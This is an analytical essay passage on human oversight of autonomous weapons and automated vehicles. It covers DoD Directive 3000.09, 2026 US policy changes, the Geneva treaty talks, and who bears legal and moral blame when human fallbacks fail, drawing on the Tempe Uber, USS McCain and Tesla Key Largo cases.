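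The best-known requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Almost every part of this requirement leaves room for interpretation. It calls for judgment rather than control, and it covers the use of force in general, so it doesn't require a decision about each target. Because it includes commanders, the judgment can come from an officer who decides in the morning to switch the weapon on. Because it applies to design, a weapon can meet it by giving people the opportunity to use their judgment, whether or not they use it. The directive's glossary defines "failure", "target selection" and "operating state", but not which levels of judgment are appropriate.

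One argument for this flexibility is that a single level of human intervention would have to suit both the ship and the munition over the town. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want to avoid a single level, but they would have states agree publicly on the level for each kind of use, whereas the directive leaves that decision to officials.

Another requirement is closer to a fallback. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. For example, this applies to a munition that hasn't found its target radar by the end of its allotted time. The request for input resembles a self-driving car's takeover request, except that the weapon may end the engagement if nobody responds.

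It has the same weakness as a takeover request, since the weapon must detect that it has reached a limit. A weapon can usually tell from a clock and a satellite position that it has passed its time limit or left its area, but not that it has misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was in its assigned place and fired at once, so these limits would probably not have triggered a request for human intervention.

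Other provisions of the directive deal with such mistakes. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Its displays must show operators clearly what it is doing, and operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained. The directive's definition of failure includes human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. Under the directive, designers should reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's goals, which doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target.

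Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. Three officials take part each time, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must check, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need.

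Some weapons don't need the review. They include operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against urgent or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The ship's missile defence would qualify, as would a system that protects a deployed drone or unmanned vessel in the same way. Amoroso and Tamburrini's original exception covered only sites and vehicles with people in them.

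Exempt systems must still meet the general standards for design, testing and training. They must also let operators intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. The directive doesn't specify how much damage is unacceptable or how many seconds an operator needs. These omissions matter because the exemption is for defence against very fast attacks, when supervisors have the least time to intervene. If tests showed that supervisors nearly always intervened too late, one could argue that the system didn't meet the definition of operator-supervised and therefore needed senior approval.

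So the directive doesn't require every weapon to have a person in the loop, or even on the loop. The radar-hunting munition could fly over the town with nobody watching if the senior officials approved that use and the attack was otherwise lawful, though the officials might well refuse.

Opinions differ on whether the directive, first issued in 2012, has held back autonomous weapons. According to Lawfare, some department leaders treated its extra review as a barrier to developing such weapons, and the 2023 revision was mainly meant to clarify the policy. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new text seemed designed to make them easier to deploy. Both accounts of the revision could be right, since a clearer procedure is also easier to complete.

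### The American changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which describes how American forces decide what to attack, without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News saw it, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems where a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

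On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, that is a move from L3 or above to L4, and possibly L5. But the chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that it "is not a replacement for human thinking".

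A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be true of today's AI without contradicting a doctrine about the future. It is harder to reconcile with older weapons such as Patriot, which can fire automatically, unless the official meant only newer AI or didn't count automatic firing as a critical decision.

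On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, an order on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle.

The order could lead to looser or tighter rules. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to adopt only AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines a system as controllable if it is possible to monitor the system and its results and to take corrective action when necessary. This definition nearly describes a human fallback, but it doesn't mention a person or a time limit. The order also doesn't specify whether the Pentagon should keep the phrase about human judgment.

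The order also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or alter it significantly without the government's approval. An army doesn't want its supplier to be able to switch off a weapon during a battle, but the rule also means that a company engineer who notices a dangerous fault can't stop the system directly and has to persuade the government to act. The clause appeared after a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

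A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what a rushed update might weaken. He worried that testing would be shortened and that commanders and operators would lose some of their ability to use their own judgment. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily introduced weapon into killing allied soldiers or local civilians so that the host country would expel American forces. A human fallback who has practised only on accidental faults may not be ready for one designed to look convincing.

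Others wanted to change the directive's definitions. CSIS argues that the rules should treat the whole "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. At present, software that only points out possible targets does not make a weapon autonomous if an operator still selects them. But if the software finds hundreds of targets a day and the operator accepts nearly all of them, it has more influence than the directive's categories suggest. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a more modest update.

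The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update. It may have missed the deadline or changed the directive without publishing the new text, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version still applies unless the Pentagon has replaced it.

The Pentagon has been reorganising to get more autonomous weapons into service. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. An internal memo of 30 November set a target of October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Its mission is to build up cheap unmanned forces quickly. If one supervisor has to watch many of these machines, the military will also face the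 waiting times that trouble the operators of driverless taxis.

### The talks in Geneva

A new government can change a national policy, which is one reason many countries want a treaty. Their main forum has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

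In November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, a review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal force, which could range from a binding protocol to the convention to a set of political commitments. The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible.

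Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument that would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict others. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The month before, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution. It called for negotiations on an instrument, not an immediate ban, so the two figures measure support for different things. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, and the Stop Killer Robots campaign considered the result weak.

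The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they reject human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a Russian statement from 2018, "We do not doubt the necessity of maintaining human control over the machine". The American position at the time rested on the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". In those earlier talks, military powers tended to prefer that each state review its own weapons under existing law. However, states may apply very different standards, and a state can change its standards from one year to the next. The American order to revise the directive every year makes such changes more likely, whatever the revisions contain.

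The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal differs from Amoroso and Tamburrini's plan mainly in what happens when no specific rule covers a weapon. A munition that attacks only radars might fall outside these bans if it behaved predictably, but it would still need human supervision and limits on where and how long it could operate. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's plan, a person would have to choose the target unless states had agreed on an exception.

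The plan is safer if states would otherwise exploit gaps in the rules, but it is harder to negotiate. States would have to agree on an exception for each kind of defensive system they wanted to run at L4, and a rival could block an exception in a forum that works by consensus. Countries that already depend on such systems would be unlikely to join a treaty before securing their exceptions.

Any treaty would also be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a missile waits for approval may depend on a software setting that its owner can change in minutes. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest measures for verification and building confidence, and suggest that states tell one another which exceptions they propose and why. Sharing this would at least make a state's intentions clear. After a disputed attack, a tamper-proof record of who approved what and when would be more useful,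 if the state were willing to hand it over.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

States have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons, perhaps because hardly any leader wants to give up that decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping people in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

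These are political commitments, with no inspections to confirm that anyone is keeping them. The Straits Times reports that security experts from the United States and China continue to call for guardrails on military AI, including when it involves nuclear weapons.

The 2022 commitment covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the order to fire, so it would seem to protect the role of an officer like Stanislav Petrov, who judged whether a warning was real before passing it on. The agreement between Biden and Xi mentions only the decision to fire. A government could replace that officer with software and still comply, as long as a person gave the final order. That person might have just minutes to decide, with only the software's warning to go on.

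## Who is responsible when the human fallback fails

A leader who ordered a nuclear strike because of a false software warning would have made the final decision, but might not deserve all the blame. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when drivers, sailors or soldiers fail to stop a machine.

Being responsible can mean deserving moral blame, being guilty of a crime or having to pay the victims. The same person isn't always responsible in all three senses. An employer, for example, often has to pay for damage that a careless employee caused, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

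### When blame is fair

Applied to a human fallback, the conditions that Crootof and colleagues suggest for fair blame are:

- power: controls that work, and permission to use them;
- information: knowledge of the failure, or signs of it that a person doing the job properly would have noticed;
- judgment: the training to choose a sensible response, and a fit state of mind in which to choose it;
- time: enough of it to notice, decide and act before the harm occurs.

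Someone who had all four and carelessly let the harm happen deserves blame, but someone who lacked one of them usually doesn't, unless they caused the lack themselves. A driver who is watching a film has no information about the road, and a drunk pilot has poor judgment, but both could have avoided this, so they are to blame for choosing to watch the film or to drink. If the pilot's judgment is poor because the airline made him work a double shift, the airline deserves much of the blame.

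These conditions are close to the four that Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight, but the two lists differ on intentions. Suppose an operator sees that a robot is about to injure a colleague he dislikes and chooses not to press the stop button. His bad intentions make him useless as a safeguard and more to blame than someone who panicked.

Blaming one person doesn't reduce the blame that others deserve. If a driver and an engineer could each have prevented a death, both may be fully to blame for it. When a court divides damages, the shares must add up to 100 per cent, which can make it seem that one party's fault excuses the other's.

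### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person in an automated system can do the reverse, protecting the machine's reputation by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. She also calls operators "liability sponges" when they take on responsibility that would otherwise have no clear owner. A company may put a person in this position deliberately, or it may happen without anyone planning it.

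Elish's first example is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators had shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, partly because the control room gave them wrong information about the water level. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

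The rules for certifying autopilots can also leave the pilot to blame when a handover fails. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) found that responsibility likewise stayed with people throughout the history of autopilots and cruise control, even as machines took over more of their work.

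Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands too quickly, a software error made the machine deliver a dose while indicating that it hadn't. The press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' complaints of pain. She concludes that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form straight after a well-publicised accident. We can't tell from one case whether the delay or the technicians' lack of warning did more to spare them blame.

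Elish writes about how the American public assigns blame, not about legal liability. A few well-known accidents can't show how often operators take blame they don't deserve, and she doesn't claim that the operators in her cases made no mistakes. A careless operator could easily misuse her idea as an excuse.

### The person who accepted the job

One could argue that a person who takes on the duty after training and clear warnings should bear the blame for failing in it. This argument is persuasive when the person chose to neglect the duty, for example by watching television while supervising a car.

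Agreeing to do something doesn't make it possible. A lifeguard who signs a contract to watch ten beaches at once still can't see them all, and the employer who wrote the contract knows it. The agreement makes it fair to blame the lifeguard for failing to do what a reasonable person in that job would have done, such as staying awake, but not for a drowning he couldn't have seen.

A warning also shows that whoever gave it knew about the danger. Suppose a careful test driver has a dangerous lapse of attention once every 500 hours on average. A company that runs 100 cars for eight hours a day should then expect a lapse on most days. Drivers can't predict when they will lapse, but the company can be nearly certain that some of them will, and only the company can add a second driver or an alarm.

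A company's warnings can also contradict the rest of its message. In 2015 Elon Musk said a new release of Tesla's steering software was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", but also that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Consumers may have even less real choice than employees. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes contracts that make customers responsible for supervising AI that they don't understand and can't be expected to understand.

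### The Uber test car in Tempe

An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

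The operator could brake or steer at any moment, and she probably had enough time to prevent the crash. The car approached at 45 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second. If it could brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 29 metres to stop, so she had to brake at least 1.4 seconds before the impact. An operator who saw Herzberg when the software first detected her would have had about four seconds to react. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have been able to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

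Chiodo and colleagues note that the car's first warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for an operator relying on it to prevent the crash. Avery (2022) describes the crash as a last-second handoff from the machine to the driver, but Uber's operators were supposed to watch the road throughout, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, rather than wait for a handoff.

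The operator lacked only information, which she missed because she was looking at her phone. The investigators ruled out fatigue, drugs and inexperience, and named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. They also called such distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and listed Uber's failure to guard against it as a contributing cause. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019).

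After the crash, Uber made several changes that the operator had no power to make herself. It put a second person back in each car, turned the Volvo's emergency braking on again, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It also installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The camera in the Tempe car had only recorded the operator.

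Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors decided in March 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, eight months before the NTSB finished its report. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, although Chiodo and colleagues write that the operator bore all the civil liability too.

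It was fair to blame the operator for using her phone. The result still looks like a moral crumple zone, because only the operator faced criminal charges, and the company's contribution appeared mainly in a report that doesn't assign blame. American law also bars victims from using such a report as evidence in a suit for damages.

### The captain of the McCain

The captain of the USS John S. McCain, who had chosen a steering mode he didn't fully understand, had less to do with the mistake that killed ten of his sailors.

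The US Navy at first charged him with negligent homicide, dereliction of duty and hazarding a vessel. In May 2018 he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. He received a reprimand, lost some pay and agreed to retire. A chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering system also pleaded guilty to dereliction. Civilian safety investigators later found that the main cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. The Navy decided to replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

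The captain had the power and plenty of time to choose a steering mode, but he lacked information about the mode because the people who should have taught him didn't understand it either. He is easier to blame for delaying a larger and more experienced watch, because he had everything he needed to make that decision well. Officers had advised him to bring on that watch before the ship entered one of the world's busiest shipping lanes.

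Navies traditionally hold a captain accountable for whatever happens on the ship. This gives captains a strong reason to check everything they can, but they can't check what a badly designed screen hides. The tradition justifies removing a captain from command more than it justifies a criminal conviction.

### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle that two people were standing beside. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. He had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

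Benavides's family and her boyfriend settled with the driver and sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had led them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed the driver. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the division of fault may not be final.

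The driver deserved much of the blame under the four conditions. He could have braked if he had kept his eyes on the road, and he admitted his mistake. But drivers often drop their phones, and a carmaker can predict that some will trust the car while they look for them. The jury seems to have accepted both points.

It mattered a great deal that the victims were bystanders. Tschider notes that in some American states a person who is more than half at fault for an accident recovers nothing. Under such a rule, a driver who was 67 per cent at fault and sued for his own injuries would get nothing from the carmaker, even though a jury had found its design partly to blame. Companies can therefore avoid paying for many accidents by showing that the person they relied on made a mistake, often one that better design should have prevented.

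### How people share out blame

Jurors bring ordinary intuitions about blame, and psychologists have tested some of these. In experiments published in 2020, Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control, with one driving and the other able to override. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both did, for example because the machine drove badly and the human failed to step in, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

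This is the position of a human fallback, who has to act after the machine has failed. Awad and colleagues worried that the public would therefore react too weakly to faulty automation and put too little pressure on its makers. The Miami jury's two-to-one split is consistent with their finding, but a single verdict, based on the evidence in that case, is weak evidence for it.

Liu and Du, by contrast, found that people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a human caused a similar one. The two results may be compatible, since people could hold machines to a high standard in general and still blame the human when they can identify a human error. The participants in all these experiments read short descriptions in which the facts were clear. A real jury first has to decide whether the driver had time to react, and may see a video of the driver looking away.

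Operators may also judge themselves less harshly than others do. Those without a real choice may feel detached from a crash, as in the drone experiment *Don't blame me*. But outsiders who don't know how little choice the operators had could easily blame them more.

### Crimes, commanders and states

In war, three kinds of legal responsibility may apply when a weapon kills civilians and nobody stops it.

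The first is individual criminal responsibility. A war crime requires a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, this state of mind is normally intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, for deliberate attacks on civilians. Carelessness was not enough in either court. An honest mistake, even a bad one, by the officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after a Patriot hit the F/A-18 would therefore not be a war crime.

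Command responsibility allows a court to convict a commander for crimes by subordinates. The commander must have had effective control over the subordinates, must have known or had reason to know about the crimes, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The rule is hard to apply to machines because a weapon can't form an intention, so it can't commit a crime for the commander to prevent. If a human supervisor merely failed to notice a malfunction, no subordinate has committed a crime either.

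A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and must make reparation if they break the law of war, even if nobody proves a crime. But a state can argue that its forces broke no rule because they took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake. Victims often have no court in which to challenge this. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians who died on Iran Air flight 655, without admitting legal liability.

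A weapon could therefore destroy a village without anyone having committed a crime. Writers on autonomous weapons call this an accountability gap. The gap already exists when soldiers kill civilians by honest mistake, but it could become much wider if software makes more of the decisions.

### Can a careful commander close the gap?

The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks careful decisions about deployment largely remove the problem. A conscientious commander would use an autonomous weapon only where they could tell the conditions for permissible killing were met. A commander who used it elsewhere would be responsible for the unacceptable harm that followed. On this view, the important decision comes before the attack, so it doesn't matter much whether anyone can press a stop button later.

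The position depends on how much a commander can control by giving an order. Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, offers a definition of "robust tracking control". A commander has control over whether an outcome x occurs if:

1. there is an order the commander can give;
2. if the commander gave it, x would occur, in this situation and in all relevantly similar ones;
3. if the commander didn't give it, x wouldn't occur, again in all relevantly similar situations.

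The second condition rules out luck. A commander who sends a munition over a town and happens to hit a radar didn't control that outcome if the munition would have hit a school had the radar been in a slightly different position. Himmelreich accepts that a commander may control only a probability, so x could be "the munition strikes a lawful target at least 95 times in 100".

Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that commanders in a disordered battle can rarely be sure enough that the real situation resembles the one they had in mind. It may have changed since they gave the order, and opposing machines may interact too fast for anyone to foresee the result.

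Suppose the situation matches the commander's picture of it with probability q. The munition strikes lawfully 99 per cent of the time when it does, but only 30 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a lawful strike is then:

0.99q + 0.3(1 − q)

The chance is 98 per cent over an empty desert, where q might be 0.99, and 71 per cent over a town, where q might be 0.6. Improving the munition's performance in expected conditions from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly help over the town, because most of the error comes from unexpected conditions.

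Burri could accept all this and reply that a conscientious commander wouldn't send the munition over the town. That seems right as moral advice, but the disagreement is about commanders who do send it. Amoroso and Tamburrini think such a commander could plausibly claim not to have foreseen what happened, and might escape conviction because it would require proof of intent or knowledge. The people who designed, programmed and tested the weapon could each point to how small their part was. A commander who ignored an explicit warning about the town would be much easier to convict, at least in a court that accepts recklessness as grounds for guilt.

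Written limits on deployment could make it harder for a commander who signs an order that breaks them to claim that nobody had thought about the risk. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the chair of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons circulated a summary in April 2026 that calls on states to keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command and within a defined area. It also calls on states to ensure that people can anticipate the weapons' effects and switch them off in time.

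### The supervisor who doesn't press stop

A supervisor who watches an autonomous weapon attack civilians and does not intervene has failed to act, which criminal law punishes only under certain conditions. The tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia convicted people for omissions when the accused had a legal duty to act and was able to, the failure led to the crime, and the accused either intended the result or was aware of it and accepted it.

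A duty probably exists. The law of war requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one, and a supervisor's orders may also require it. The other conditions depend on what happened at the console:

| What the supervisor did | Able to prevent the harm? | Guilty state of mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a school bus with 20 seconds to spare and let the attack go on | Yes | Yes |
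| Recognised the bus one second before impact | No | No |
| Saw only a symbol for "enemy vehicle" | In principle | No |
| Was asleep or looking at a phone | Yes, if attentive | No |

Only the first supervisor clearly meets the requirements, and even that supervisor's conviction at the International Criminal Court would be uncertain, because the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions outside command responsibility. The fourth supervisor is in a similar position to the operator in Tempe. An Arizona prosecutor could charge her because the state punishes some kinds of carelessness, which a war crimes court normally can't do. Military law can punish a soldier for neglecting a duty, as it did the McCain's captain, but the conviction would be for failing at a job, even though civilians died.

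A supervisor with a stop button does little to close the accountability gap, because the usual reasons a human fallback fails, such as a misleading display, too little time or fading attention, are also reasons a court would acquit. Giving the supervisor more time and clearer information would make deserved convictions fairer and would probably prevent more deaths. JURIST mentions proposals to require "sufficient time" for intervention, which would help with both.

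### What each remedy encourages

Legal rules affect how companies and armies design the fallback's job, as well as who pays after an accident. Suppose an alarm that detects distracted drivers would cost a carmaker $10 million and prevent accidents that do $20 million of harm. The alarm is worth buying, but a carmaker that expects to pay for a third of the harm would save only about $6.7 million, so it has a financial reason to leave the alarm out. In the Miami case, punitive damages raised Tesla's bill from a third of the victims' losses to nearly twice their total losses, and a carmaker that expected verdicts like that would buy the alarm.

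Manufacturer liability gives the people who design the takeover a reason to make it manageable. This incentive is weaker if the manufacturer can shift the cost back to the user. Tschider lists several ways to do this, including limiting liability by contract and arguing that the user was careless. Makers of American weapons have further protection, which Cummings wants to end. A manufacturer also has little control over an employer who gives the operator a 12-hour shift.

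Tschider proposes a law that would move liability from "humans in the loop" to "humans outside the loop", the people who design, test, deploy and manage an AI system. A regulator would enforce their duties, and injured people could also sue. In Tempe, this approach would have covered the decision to remove the second operator as well as the software. Its weakness is that many companies may have contributed to a failure, and each can blame the others.

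Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British cases about asbestos. Some workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, had breathed asbestos at several workplaces, and doctors couldn't tell which employer's fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords held each employer liable for its share of the exposure, because each had materially increased the risk. A court could treat a software company, a carmaker and a fleet operator in the same way. Dividing liability between them would be harder, because asbestos exposure can be measured in years, while there is no agreed unit for how much a confusing screen or a long shift adds to the risk. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could recover full damages from any one responsible employer. That rule is better for victims, and applying it to autonomous systems would give each company a reason to check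 on its partners.

In 2016, Crootof proposed "war torts" for autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. A state would have to pay when its autonomous weapon seriously violated the law of war, even if no person had acted intentionally or recklessly. This would give armies a reason to test weapons thoroughly and to give supervisors enough time, because an honest mistake would no longer excuse the state from paying. However, a rich state might accept the payments as a cost of war, and somebody would have to create a court that could order them.

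Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation can't replace criminal punishment, which condemns the wrong and the person who did it. That is a good reason to keep prosecuting people who intend harm or knowingly allow it. The objection is weaker against Crootof, who meant war torts to work alongside criminal law and cover cases where there is nobody to convict.

Giving the human fallback immunity, as the UK does for a user-in-charge while the car drives itself, has the most direct effect on moral crumple zones. If the company can't blame the user, it has to build a car that copes when the user does nothing. Immunity could also make people careless, so it is better suited to a user who may look away until the car asks for help than to an operator whose whole job is to watch the road. Complete immunity for the operator in Tempe would have removed one of her reasons to put her phone down. An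 employer or legislator could instead protect operators who tried to do the job but failed because it was too hard, and hold responsible those who ignored it. Immunity also needs to come with liability for a company or a state, so that victims have somebody to claim compensation from.
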